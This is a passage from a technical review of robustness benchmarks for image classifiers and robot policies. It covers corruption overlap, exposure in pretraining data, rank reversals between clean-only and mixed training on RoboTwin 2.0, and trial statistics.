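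The robustness of network m to corruption c is R(m, c), its accuracy under the corruption divided by its clean accuracy. The overlapping score is

O = max{0, ½ · [ (R(m₁, 2) − R(m₀, 2)) / (R(m₂, 2) − R(m₀, 2)) + (R(m₂, 1) − R(m₀, 1)) / (R(m₁, 1) − R(m₀, 1)) ]}.

Each fraction is the carry-over defined earlier, computed with R instead of plain accuracy. The score is 1 if the two corruptions are identical and 0 if training on either one gives no benefit on the other.

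The accuracies below are invented, with noise as corruption 1 and blur as corruption 2.

| Network | Clean | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₀, clean images only | 80 | 40 | 48 |
| m₁, trained with noise | 80 | 72 | 56 |
| m₂, trained with blur | 80 | 44 | 68 |

Dividing by the clean accuracy of 80 gives m₀ a robustness of 0.50 to noise and 0.60 to blur. Training with noise raises robustness to blur from 0.60 to 0.70, while training with blur raises it to 0.85, so the first fraction is 0.10/0.25 = 0.40. Training with blur raises robustness to noise from 0.50 to 0.55, while training with noise raises it to 0.90, so the second fraction is 0.05/0.40 = 0.125. The overlapping score is the average of the two fractions, about 0.26.

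Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, also overlapped considerably with one another. The results were very similar for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend much on the architecture.

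Laugros and colleagues split ImageNet-C into eight corruptions that overlap a lot (noise, blur and pixelation) and the remaining seven. More than half of the benchmark therefore tests related abilities, and a method that helps with fine texture can improve its average score without helping much elsewhere. They compared four robust versions of ResNet-50 with the standard one. They also searched for corruptions that didn't overlap with any in ImageNet-C and found two. "Border" paints the edges of an image a single shade, and "obstruction" covers a square somewhere inside it.

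The table shows the change in corruption error, the error relative to AlexNet's, compared with the standard ResNet-50. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Training | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized-ImageNet | −10 | −5 | +3 | +6 |
| AugMix | −15 | −8 | −3 | 0 |
| Adversarial noise | −21 | −5 | +5 | +8 |
| DeepAugment | −22 | −10 | +7 | +9 |

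DeepAugment was the best of the four on ImageNet-C and the worst on both new corruptions. This is stronger evidence against general robustness than the results on ImageNet-C̄, where every method still beat standard augmentation. But it comes from only two corruptions, which Laugros and colleagues chose because they did not overlap with the benchmark.

### Predicting robustness to natural changes

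Synthetic corruptions are easy-to-make substitutes for the changes that models encounter in use. In a second paper, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) studied which selections of synthetic corruptions are the best substitutes. They computed overlapping scores for 40 corruptions and grouped those with similar patterns of overlap. Five of the six groups had an obvious theme (spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour), and the sixth was a mixture.

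They checked the groups on 21 image classifiers with different architectures and training. The correlation between the models' robustness to one corruption and their robustness to another averaged 0.67 when both corruptions were in the same group and 0.10 when they were in different groups.

Laugros and colleagues then assembled 1,000 random benchmarks for each of several designs. For each benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the models' accuracy losses on the synthetic corruptions and their accuracy losses on five sets of natural images. These included photographs that ResNet-50 models misclassify, artistic renditions, sketches, objects in unusual positions, and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

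| Groups represented | Corruptions per group | Total corruptions | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

Prediction improved with more groups and with more corruptions per group. Replacing corruptions in the 12-corruption design so that some groups dominated lowered the correlation from 0.740 to as low as 0.680. ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions but reached only 0.702, slightly below the average for benchmarks with one corruption from each group. Adding a different kind of corruption to a benchmark is therefore more useful than adding another type of noise.

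The advantage is modest, and it doesn't hold for every set of natural images. ImageNet-C predicted losses on ImageNet-V2 better than the largest balanced design, with a correlation of 0.857 against 0.785, and Laugros and colleagues do not explain why. Some of the 21 models had also been trained on synthetic corruptions. The "natural" images here include sketches and paintings, so a different selection could be best for predicting robustness to something like dirt on a camera lens.

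Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether robustness to synthetic corruptions extends to natural ones. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it does when the two are perceptually similar, and that the results may have differed because the studies used different image sets. The benefit of covering more groups fits the similarity explanation, since a varied benchmark is more likely to include a corruption similar to any given natural one.

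### Transfer in one direction

The overlapping score averages the benefit in both directions, which hides cases where training on one corruption helps with another but not the reverse. If the benefit is 0.5 one way and −0.5 the other, the score is zero. Only the direction from training to test is relevant when researchers use the score to decide whether a test corruption is unseen.

*Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) reports a large difference of this kind. An obfuscation alters a forbidden image so that an automated filter misses it but people can still recognise it. The benchmark has 22 obfuscations, with 19 available for training and three held out. They are fixed procedures with random settings and are not computed for a particular model, so they count as corruptions in the sense used here.

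One training obfuscation shrinks the image and places it on an unrelated photograph. Another places the shrunken image on a blurred copy of itself. Training a ResNet-50 on images with photograph backgrounds raised its accuracy on those with blurred backgrounds by more than 30%, but training on blurred backgrounds raised accuracy on photograph backgrounds by less than 10%. A plausible reason is that a network that has learned to ignore an unrelated photograph can also ignore a blurred background, while training on blurred backgrounds doesn't teach it to ignore competing objects.

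How an obfuscation is made can also be a misleading guide to transfer. One held-out obfuscation fits the image into a photograph at an angle, for example on a phone screen. It combines two training obfuscations, a change of perspective and placement on a photograph, but training on either of them helped only slightly. By contrast, training on images with thin lines of pixels shifted back and forth considerably improved accuracy on a held-out obfuscation that overlays a coloured pattern. As Stimberg and colleagues added the training obfuscations one by one, accuracy on the held-out ones jumped when they added a helpful one and otherwise stayed roughly flat.

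Stimberg and colleagues also tested released models that had not been trained on any of the obfuscations. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, was slightly worse than a comparable ImageNet model on two of the held-out obfuscations but better on the phone-screen one. They suspect that CLIP's pretraining data contained similar images, because phone-screen images look more like natural photographs than images with the other two obfuscations do. If so, the phone-screen obfuscation was not unseen for CLIP, even though it was held out of the benchmark's training set.

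### Perturbations in pretraining data

This problem affects models pretrained on web data in general. Web photographs include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones, and web text contains many typing errors. If developers fine-tune a language model on carefully edited text and then test it on misspelled questions, the model has already seen misspellings in pretraining. Experiments by Mintun and colleagues, on much smaller networks, suggest that even rare examples can make a corruption familiar.

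Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to test image models on distortions that are rare even in web-scale data. They chose six:

- Mosaic rebuilds the image from small pictures of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts horizontal segments of the image and its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping figures.
- Stickers covers it with patches from other images.
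- Luminance checkerboard makes neighbouring squares lighter and darker.

Each distortion has five strengths, and the test set has 273 photographs in each of 16 broad classes. Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C is closer to the LAION training data than LAION-C is. First, they found the similar images mentioned earlier by searching LAION for the names of the corruptions and related terms. Second, recent models' scores had levelled off on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, while their scores on LAION-C were lower and varied much more. Third, they measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of image features in two collections. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

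The search is good evidence that ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer unseen. It would be less useful for proving that a distortion is absent, since few people mention image quality in a caption. LAION-C's difficulty is only weak evidence that its distortions are unseen. Li and colleagues set the highest strength of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision model could only guess, so the dataset would be hard even if the distortions were familiar.

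FID has the same weakness as the average distance that Mintun and colleagues rejected. It compares whole collections, so a few thousand mosaics among hundreds of millions of images would hardly change it. Photo mosaics and glitch art are popular enough that some are probably in LAION. Together, the three results indicate that LAION-C is less familiar to these models than ImageNet-C, but they do not establish that it is entirely unseen.

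Li and colleagues also tested 19 people on LAION-C and found that the best models now match or outperform the best of them. This is some of the better evidence that large models are robust to more than the common corruptions in their training data. It also counts against the explanation that web-trained models do well on ImageNet-C only because they have seen its corruptions, though this exposure probably explains part of their advantage.

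Researchers can sometimes measure how exposure affects scores on clean test questions by separating the questions that overlap with training data from those that don't. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier audit of question-answering datasets, which found that most test questions had an answer or a close paraphrase in the training data and that models scored much worse on the rest. The same approach could work for perturbations, by comparing scores on distortions that are common in the pretraining data with scores on rare ones. But it requires access to that data, which many developers don't publish.

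### Open training data in robot benchmarks

The RoboTwin 2.0 leaderboard restricts entries to clean demonstrations only in the last stage of training. *GreenWAM* identifies two entries, ME-Dex-1.0 and X-WAM, whose pretraining data included the benchmark's randomised scenes.

X-WAM's report lists 27,500 RoboTwin episodes in pretraining, which matches the benchmark's usual set of 2,500 clean and 25,000 randomised demonstrations. ME-Dex-1.0 was exposed to RoboTwin data indirectly, because it started from parts of an earlier model, Motus, whose report lists the same number of episodes. A reader who checked only ME-Dex-1.0's own training could miss this.

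The reports for three other entries don't state whether pretraining included randomised scenes, so readers can't tell whether those scenes were unseen. One of them, WorldScape Policy 2.0, lists 35,700 RoboTwin episodes without dividing them into clean and randomised. All three entries may well have followed the leaderboard's rules.

The scores also don't show whether a model saw the test perturbations in training. In randomised scenes, ME-Dex-1.0 has the highest success rate on the leaderboard (68.1%), but X-WAM reached only 25.8% despite its exposure, while OLA-Sem reached 67.6% with no such exposure, according to *GreenWAM*.

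The *GreenWAM* policy had no RoboTwin data in pretraining, but the data in its last training stage was not strictly clean. The team replaced the table, walls and floor with artificial textures in 50% of the training samples and altered the colours in 80%. The leaderboard permits such augmentation, and the paper describes it openly. RoboTwin's randomised scenes also vary the background and lighting, so new backgrounds were partly a seen perturbation for this policy, while added clutter and changes in table height were unseen.

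Jiang and colleagues tested how well a policy could score if a team deliberately collected training data close to the test. They used SimplerEnv, which simulates real robot setups. The benchmark doesn't restrict the training data, but researchers usually train policies for its WidowX robot arm on BridgeData V2, a collection of real-world demonstrations, so a high score seems to show that a policy can cope with the change from real to simulated scenes.

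The test has four tasks with 24 fixed starting positions each. For each task, Jiang and colleagues recorded 120 scripted demonstrations in the same simulator, five around each starting position. They moved the objects by up to 2.5 mm and rotated them by up to 15 degrees, so the training scenes were almost identical to the test scenes. They trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task, with no pretraining on robot data.

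Together, the four small policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, or 94.8%. The reported result for X-VLA, a general policy with 900 million parameters and broad pretraining, was 92 of 96, or 95.8%. A policy similar in design to the small ones but several times larger succeeded in none of the trials after training on BridgeData. The small policies' success therefore came mainly from the training data, although the designs were not identical.

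Jiang and colleagues adjusted the scripted demonstrations to show that a high score was possible on the fixed starting positions, so the small policies' 94.8% is a biased estimate of how well such policies work. They do not claim that these policies are as capable as X-VLA. But the score proves that a policy can do nearly perfectly on this benchmark without coping with any change from real to simulated scenes. They recommend that benchmarks either restrict the training data or require teams to report how close it is to the test.

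They do not consider RoboTwin 2.0 vulnerable to this problem, because its training data already cover the test scenes or come close to doing so. That is true when teams train on both clean and randomised demonstrations. On the clean-only leaderboard, however, the randomised scenes are supposed to be new, and pretraining can remove the difference between training and test, as the scripted demonstrations did in SimplerEnv.

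### Checks for a claim that a perturbation was unseen

The first two checks below require only the published reports. The others need additional data, new tests or retraining.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the names of augmentations and test corruptions | Direct use of a test corruption in training | Similar transformations with different names |
| Trace every training stage, including inherited models | Disclosed exposure in pretraining | Exposure that a report leaves out |
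| Search the pretraining data | Examples of the perturbation | Examples without a telling caption, and all private data |
| Compute the minimal sample distance | Augmentations that resemble a test corruption | Similarities that the features represent poorly, and anything in pretraining |
| Compute the overlapping score | Corruptions that train related abilities | Transfer in one direction, and effects that appear only in larger models |
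| Test on a second, dissimilar set of corruptions | Gains that are limited to the first benchmark | Familiar corruptions that remain in the second set |
| Vary the test within the range of the training data | Dependence on fixed test conditions | Exposure that covers the whole range |

The last check is useful in robotics, where test scenes are often fixed. Jiang and colleagues applied it to CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot attempts chains of five tasks. The official test always starts the blocks in the same positions, although their positions vary in training. When the blocks started elsewhere within the training range, the X-VLA model completed an average of 3.14 tasks per chain instead of 4.17. New task sequences from the official generator hardly changed the score, so testing on those alone would have missed the drop.

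For large pretrained models, these checks can rarely prove that a perturbation was unseen, even though they can show when one was seen. Proof would require control over all the training data, which researchers have when they train a small network from scratch. Otherwise, the accurate description is usually "unseen in fine-tuning", with a list of the augmentations used and what is known about the pretraining data.

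## How the ranking of models depends on the protocol

People mostly use benchmark scores to compare models, and the choice of protocol can change the ranking. Adding corrupted training examples raises some models' scores much more than others'.

### When the order reverses

Suppose that model A leads model B by d points on a test with perturbations U after clean-only training. Let G be the number of points a model gains on that test when researchers add the perturbations T to its training data:

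G = S(T, U) − S(∅, U).

Model B overtakes model A after mixed training if and only if

G_B − G_A > d.

The ranking depends on the difference between the models' gains, not on how large the gains are. If A leads B by 10 points and both gain 40, A keeps its lead, but if A gains 2 and B gains 13, B finishes one point ahead.

Here are four invented models, all tested on the same perturbations:

| Model | Clean-only training | Mixed training | Gain |
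|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| D | 20 | 78 | 58 |

Model B starts 10 points behind A but gains 15 more, so it finishes ahead. Model C also gains 15 points more than A, but it starts 20 points behind, so it remains behind A. Model D rises from last place to second.

The rank correlation between the two columns is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σδ² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and δ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Models A and D each move two places and models B and C one place each, so Σδ² = 10 and ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. For these models, the ranking after clean-only training gives no information about the ranking after mixed training, even though three of the six pairs keep their order.

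Models that score low after training only on clean data have more room to improve when trained on corrupted data, since no score can exceed 100%. This limit can close the gap between two models but can't by itself reverse their order, because two models that both reach 100% are tied. But when all the models end up close to 100%, a difference of a point or less decides their order, however far apart they were after training only on clean data.

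### RoboTwin 2.0 with clean demonstrations only

RoboTwin 2.0 is a good test case because robotics teams regularly use it with both protocols. It has 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as lifting a pot or stacking bowls. Its randomised scenes vary in clutter, background, lighting and table height.

Under the official leaderboard rule in Hugging Face's *RoboTwin 2.0* documentation, a team trains on 50 clean demonstrations per task, runs 100 trials per task, and reports separate success rates for clean and randomised scenes.

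*RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested five policies under this rule. RDT and Pi0 are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and both were pretrained on other data. ACT, DP and DP3 had no such pretraining. DP3 works from a three-dimensional point cloud of the scene.

| Policy | Clean scenes (%) | Randomised scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
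| DP3 | 55.2 | 5.0 |
| Pi0 | 46.4 | 16.3 |
| RDT | 34.5 | 13.7 |
| ACT | 29.7 | 1.7 |
| DP | 28.0 | 0.6 |

DP3 is the best policy in clean scenes but only third in randomised ones. The other four keep their order, so the rank correlation between the clean and randomised results is 0.7. Here only the test changes, not the training, but a similar calculation explains the change in ranking. DP3 leads Pi0 by 8.8 points in clean scenes, but its score drops by 20.1 points more than Pi0's in randomised ones.

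DP3 often fails almost completely in randomised scenes. Its success rate falls from 97% to 0% at lifting a pot and from 98% to 2% at grabbing a roller, while Pi0 still grabs the roller in 80% of randomised trials. Chen and colleagues attribute part of DP3's success in clean scenes to the simulator, which supplies perfect point clouds and cleanly separates objects from the background. Clutter probably makes this separation less useful, though they did not test each kind of variation separately. They suggest that pretraining made RDT and Pi0 more resilient.

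### RoboTwin 2.0 with randomised demonstrations added

Mixed training on this benchmark usually adds 500 randomised demonstrations per task to the 50 clean ones, so clean examples make up one-eleventh of the training data. starVLA's *RoboTwin Evaluation*, a page from an open-source project for robot policies, lists results for seven policies trained this way. The gaps below come from the unrounded success rates.

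| Policy | Clean scenes (%) | Randomised scenes (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motus | 88.7 | 87.0 | 1.6 |
| LingBot-VLA with depth | 88.6 | 86.7 | 1.9 |
| QwenOFT | 88.2 | 88.3 | −0.1 |
| LingBot-VLA without depth | 86.5 | 85.3 | 1.2 |
| Pi0.5 | 82.7 | 76.8 | 6.0 |
| X-VLA | 72.8 | 72.8 | 0.0 |
| Pi0 | 65.9 | 58.4 | 7.5 |

Pi0's success rate in randomised scenes is 42 points higher than under the official rule, and its gap between clean and randomised scenes is 7.5 points instead of 30.1. Several newer policies have almost no gap.

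Some of Pi0's improvement may come from training one policy on many tasks rather than from randomisation. Chen and colleagues trained a separate copy of Pi0 for each task, while the later result comes from a single policy trained on all 50. A shared policy can use what it learns on one task to do another, but it also has to tell the tasks apart.

Mixed training also provides 11 times as many demonstrations as clean-only training, and Pi0's success rate rose by 19.5 points in clean scenes too. To isolate the effect of randomisation, researchers would need to compare mixed training with training on 550 clean demonstrations per task.

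Results for the same policy can come from different training data. Jiang and colleagues point out that X-VLA's published RoboTwin result did not use the mixture of 50 clean and 500 randomised demonstrations. They therefore take its score, 72.8%, from a comparison with matched training data reported by the developers of another policy, ABot-M0. A table that collected each policy's published result would compare different training recipes as well as different policies.

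### The gap between clean and randomised scenes

Jiang and colleagues obtained a small gap with a deliberately simple policy, so a small gap is not necessarily a sign of robustness. The policy has about 90 million parameters and consists of a pretrained image encoder and a small network that outputs movements. It was not pretrained on large robot datasets and can't read instructions, so it identifies each task by a number.

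After training on all 27,500 clean and randomised demonstrations, the probe succeeded in 60.4% of clean trials and 59.4% of randomised ones. This one-point gap is much smaller than Pi0's gap of 7.5 points, and the probe does about as well as Pi0 in randomised scenes.

Nothing about the probe's design suggests unusual robustness, and ten of every eleven demonstrations it was trained on took place in randomised scenes, so the randomised test resembled its training data. After such training, a small gap between clean and randomised scenes shows that a policy handles both about equally well, but not that it would handle a kind of variation missing from its training data. Jiang and colleagues did not also train the probe on clean demonstrations alone, which would have shown how much its performance in randomised scenes depended on training in them.

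The success rate is more informative than the gap. MotuBrain had the best result Jiang and colleagues found under this protocol, with 95.8% in clean scenes and 96.1% in randomised ones, more than 35 points above the probe. They conclude that simple shortcuts are not enough to do well on RoboTwin 2.0. By contrast, on LIBERO, an older robot benchmark, a similar probe came within one point of the best published result on three of the four parts. A high score on RoboTwin after mixed training is therefore good evidence that a policy can do these tasks in varied scenes.

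An average gap near zero can also hide large differences on individual tasks. X-VLA hands over a block in 73% of clean trials and 37% of randomised ones, but scans an object in 14% of clean trials and 36% of randomised ones. Its differences cancel out across the 50 tasks. LingBot-VLA without depth presses an alarm clock in 93% of clean trials and 26% of randomised ones. With 100 trials in each condition, chance rarely produces a difference of more than about 14 points, so these policies do respond to the scene.

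*EWAM* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists published results under both protocols. The rank correlation between success in clean and randomised scenes is only 0.33 for the 12 policies with clean-only training, compared with 0.91 for the 14 policies with mixed training. The randomised test therefore mostly repeats the clean test's ranking after mixed training, but measures something the clean test largely misses after clean-only training.

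### Policies scored under both protocols

Eight policies have published success rates in randomised scenes under both protocols. The figures below come from *EWAM*, *PerturBot*, Chen and colleagues and starVLA, and the ranks and gains are calculated from them.

| Policy | Clean-only training (%) | Mixed training (%) | Gain (points) | Rank, clean-only to mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWAM | 72.1 | 92.8 | 20.7 | 1 to 2 |
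| InternW0 | 68.0 | 93.0 | 25.0 | 2 to 1 |
| PerturBot | 58.2 | 81.9 | 23.7 | 3 to 5 |
| Pi0.5 | 46.0 | 76.8 | 30.8 | 4 to 6 |
| ABot-M0 | 30.4 | 85.1 | 54.7 | 5 to 4 |
| X-VLA | 20.9 | 72.8 | 51.9 | 6 to 7 |
| Pi0 | 16.3 | 58.4 | 42.1 | 7 to 8 |
| Fast-WAM | 1.9 | 91.8 | 89.9 | 8 to 3 |

The rank correlation between the two protocols is 0.55, which could be due to chance with only eight policies. Eight of the 28 pairs of policies change order, and five of those involve Fast-WAM. Without Fast-WAM, the correlation rises to 0.86.

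Fast-WAM trails Pi0.5 by 44.1 points after training on clean data only, but it gains 59.1 points more than Pi0.5 from training with randomised demonstrations, so it finishes 15 points ahead. *Zeva-Ego* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports per-task results for Fast-WAM trained without randomised demonstrations. It never succeeds on most of the tasks, and nearly two-thirds of its few successes come from a single task, pressing an alarm clock.

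Both rankings are valid, but they are useful for different decisions. A team could reasonably choose Fast-WAM if it can record demonstrations in the same conditions the robot will face, but should avoid it otherwise.

Differences between training recipes can also create an apparent reversal. Huang and colleagues created Zeva-Ego by further training Pi0.5 on first-person video of people. Under the official rule, Zeva-Ego succeeds in 52.0% of randomised trials, compared with 46.0% for Pi0.5. With mixed training, it reaches 75.3%, which looks slightly worse than the 76.8% in the table for Pi0.5. But when Huang and colleagues gave the original Pi0.5 the same mixed training as Zeva-Ego, it reached 63.8%. In this fairer comparison, Zeva-Ego is ahead under both protocols.

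The difference between 63.8% and 76.8% for the same base model is larger than many differences between models. ABot-M0's score after mixed training is 85.1% in *EWAM* but 80.4% in *PerturBot*. With the lower figure, ABot-M0 falls behind PerturBot and the correlation for all eight policies becomes 0.60. Huang and colleagues use the official rule to compare their policy with those of other teams, and mixed training for controlled experiments in which only the earlier training differs.

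The protocol also affects comparisons between families of policies. Fast-WAM is a world-action model, which learns both to act and to predict how a scene will change. The table shows the two families' success rates, averaged over the policies that *EWAM* lists under each protocol.

| Training and test | Vision-language-action models (%) | World-action models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-only training, clean scenes | 61.4 | 78.4 |
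| Clean-only training, randomised scenes | 21.9 | 22.0 |
| Mixed training, randomised scenes | 86.4 | 89.5 |

World-action models are far ahead in clean scenes after clean-only training, but their lead disappears in randomised scenes. After mixed training, they are slightly ahead. Each average covers only four to six policies, and the policies differ between protocols, so the small lead after mixed training is weak evidence that one family is better.

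The highest scores under the two protocols are still far apart. With clean-only training, EWAM has the best of these published results in randomised scenes at 72.1%, ahead of ME-Dex-1.0 and InternW0, both at about 68%. The *GreenWAM* policy has the best result in clean scenes, at 87.0%. With mixed training, MotuBrain has the highest result in randomised scenes, at 96.1%.

EWAM's developers state that they used no randomised data from the test robot in the last stage of training, but its pretraining may have included randomised scenes. They also acknowledge that the policies they compare were pretrained on different data, so the scores can't show how much of EWAM's lead comes from its architecture.

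### Comparisons with closely matched training

The order seems to be more stable when the models are closely related. *PerturBot* starts from Pi0.5 and changes its training data in three ways. It adds distracting objects to the images from the robot's wrist cameras, uses more detailed descriptions of the demonstrations, and includes relabelled recordings of random movements and failed attempts. The paper tests the full method and versions with one change left out, all with the same training budget. These are the success rates in randomised scenes:

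| Policy | Clean-only training (%) | Mixed training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PerturBot | 58.2 | 81.9 |
| Without relabelled recordings | 56.2 | 80.9 |
| Without detailed descriptions | 55.4 | 80.6 |
| Without distracting objects | 49.8 | 79.3 |
| Pi0.5 (published result) | 46.0 | 76.8 |

The ranking is the same under both protocols, though some of the differences after mixed training are small enough to be due to chance. Mixed training mainly makes the differences smaller. PerturBot's lead over Pi0.5 falls from 12.2 points to 5.1, and the benefit of the distracting objects falls from 8.4 points to 2.6. The smaller benefit from distractors makes sense because the randomised demonstrations already contain clutter, so a policy trained on them has less need for artificial distractors.

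The order of these variants depends more on the test scenes than on the training protocol. The version without distracting objects comes second in clean scenes under both protocols, but fourth in randomised scenes. A team that tested only in clean scenes could easily discard the change that helps most with clutter.

The order of the models also stayed the same in a comparison by Chen and colleagues. They further pretrained RDT and Pi0 on 9,600 simulated demonstrations from 32 tasks, producing one version of each model with clean scenes and another with randomised scenes. They then trained these policies and the original ones on 50 clean demonstrations of each new task, and tested them in randomised scenes. The figures below are averages over the eight tasks with published results.

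| Extra pretraining | RDT (%) | Pi0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 22.5 |
| Clean scenes | 14.6 | 24.9 |
| Randomised scenes | 24.8 | 29.1 |

Pi0 leads RDT in every row, by 3.7 to 10.3 points. But RDT with randomised pretraining does better than the original Pi0, so a leaderboard listing only these two results would make RDT look more robust, even though Pi0 is ahead whenever the two have the same pretraining. Leaving pretraining unrestricted can therefore reverse the order of two architectures, even if every team follows the leaderboard's rule for the last stage of training.

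The CALVIN experiment by Jiang and colleagues, described earlier, included two policies besides X-VLA. With new starting positions for the blocks, the average number of tasks completed fell from 3.24 to 2.50 for GR-1 and from 2.37 to 1.87 for RoboFlamingo. The official test had overestimated all three policies but still ranked them correctly, since X-VLA stayed first and RoboFlamingo last with the new positions.

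In speech recognition, two methods that differed in only one respect swapped ranks when the training data changed. On Aurora-2, the noise removal method of Segura and colleagues beat the standard front end by almost 20 percentage points after clean training, but trailed it by about two points after multi-condition training.

The noise-trained recogniser had probably learned to cope with much of the noise on its own, so noise removal helped less, while any damage it did to the speech remained. The distracting objects in *PerturBot* also became less useful after mixed training, but never harmful. Methods that compensate for missing training data are therefore likely to look best under the clean-only protocol, and their advantage may shrink or disappear once that data is available.

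### Trial counts, averages and faulty tasks

The order of two models can also change for reasons that have little to do with the training protocol. The simplest is chance. A full RoboTwin test has 50 × 100 = 5,000 trials in each type of scene. If the trials are independent, the standard error of a success rate p is

√[p(1 − p)/5,000],

which is about 0.7 percentage points at a success rate of 50% and 0.4 at 93%. Two policies near 50% therefore have to differ by about two points, and two policies near 93% by about one, before the difference is reliable at the usual 95% level.

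InternW0's lead of 0.2 points over EWAM after mixed training is well within this margin, so the two are effectively tied. EWAM's lead of 4.1 points after clean-only training is too large to plausibly be due to chance in the trials. But these calculations don't account for the random seed used in training, which may also affect a policy's score.

If two policies face the same starting scenes, researchers can make a more precise comparison by looking at the trials in which only one policy succeeds. Suppose policy B succeeds in 50 more of the 5,000 trials than policy A, a lead of one point. If B succeeds everywhere A does and in 50 other trials, the result is strong evidence that B is better. If B succeeds in 1,050 trials where A fails and fails in 1,000 where A succeeds, the same lead could easily be due to chance. The test used by Jiang and colleagues roughly divides B's net number of extra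 successes by the square root of the number of trials in which the outcomes differ:

50/√50 ≈ 7.1 and 50/√2,050 ≈ 1.1.

A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a test statistic of about 1.64. The average success rates are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the averages alone which case applies.

Jiang and colleagues calculated how large a lead must be to count as significant whatever the outcomes of individual trials. By this strict standard, 73.7% of the claims of a new best result on RoboTwin 2.0 were significant, compared with 19.8% on LIBERO. They note that RoboTwin has fewer published results, so the leading scores are further apart. They recommend that benchmarks require each policy's result on every trial, so that a paired test could confirm much smaller improvements.

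Chance is a bigger problem on real robots, where trials are few because each one takes time and someone has to reset the scene. *EWAM* tested its policy on pouring beans, with ten trials per condition. The policy succeeded eight times in the familiar setting and six times with a new background and clutter. The 95% confidence intervals for these rates are roughly 49–94% and 31–83%, so the experiment can't show whether the new background and clutter made any difference. The paper warns against interpreting the order of its test conditions.

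Averaging the clean and randomised scores can also change the ranking. *EWAM* and *PerturBot* report such averages. In *EWAM*'s results for models trained only on clean data, 4D-WAM has a higher average than Pi0.5 (61.6% against 58.4%) but a lower score in randomised scenes (41.8% against 46.0%). X-VLA's average is slightly higher than ABot-M0's, but ABot-M0 scores more than nine points higher in randomised scenes. ImageWAM ranks fifth of 12 by average and eighth in randomised scenes.

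Equal weights count success in familiar conditions too heavily for a measure of robustness, though they would be reasonable for a robot that will spend half its time in scenes like the clean ones. The official RoboTwin rule avoids this overweighting by requiring separate scores.

Finally, some tasks may not work as intended. Hugging Face warns that the automatic success check for opening a laptop is broken. The check depends on a value that the simulator sets only when its own scripted demonstrator performs the task, not when a policy does. Hugging Face's command for running the whole benchmark therefore leaves this task out and covers 49 tasks instead of 50. An average from this command isn't strictly comparable with one that includes the laptop task.

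The starVLA results may have another problem. X-VLA never succeeds at handing over a microphone in either type of scene, while the other policies each succeed in at least 63% of trials. X-VLA may be unable to do this task, but a mistake in the setup would produce the same result.

In an average over 50 tasks, a single task can change the result by up to two points, which is more than the gap between the leading policies. In the clean scenes of the starVLA comparison, Motus is first with 88.7%, LingBot-VLA with depth is second with 88.6% and QwenOFT is third with 88.2%. QwenOFT opens a microwave in 28% of trials, its second-lowest result on any task, while the other two succeed in more than 90%. Without this task, QwenOFT would be first with 89.4%, and the other two would have 88.5% each. Readers can check for such effects only if a team publishes its results for every task, as starVLA does.

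## What each protocol costs to build and run

The main costs of a robustness benchmark are making the test set, making the training set, training the models and keeping the benchmark valid over time. Both protocols need the same perturbed test set, so most of the difference in cost between them comes from the other three.

| Cost | Clean-only protocol | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | Clean and perturbed test examples | The same |
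| Training set | Clean examples, which often exist already | Perturbed examples as well |
| Training | One run per model, or none for released models | One run per model for every mixture |
| Upkeep | New perturbations once the old ones turn up in training data | Equal training conditions for every entrant |

### Making the test set

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions at five severities to 50,000 photographs, which gives 3.75 million test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich generated them all by algorithm from photographs that already had labels. Other researchers can download the images or recreate them with the published code.

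Testing a model on all of ImageNet-C takes fairly little computation compared with training it. Training on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as making a prediction, so one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about as much as 3.8 million predictions, which is about the number a full ImageNet-C test requires. Training a network from scratch often takes around 100 passes.

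Size was more of a problem for ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark that measures whether a model's prediction stays the same while an image changes gradually. It turns each photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames. Hendrycks and Dietterich used only ten kinds of perturbation to limit storage and testing time, but the benchmark still contains over 15 million frames.

Human work can cost more than computation. LAION-C has about 131,000 distorted images, less than 4% as many as ImageNet-C, but Li and colleagues filtered the photographs by hand to remove any that could fit two classes. To compare models with people, they also ran 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. Geirhos and colleagues ran 82,880 such trials for their own comparison.

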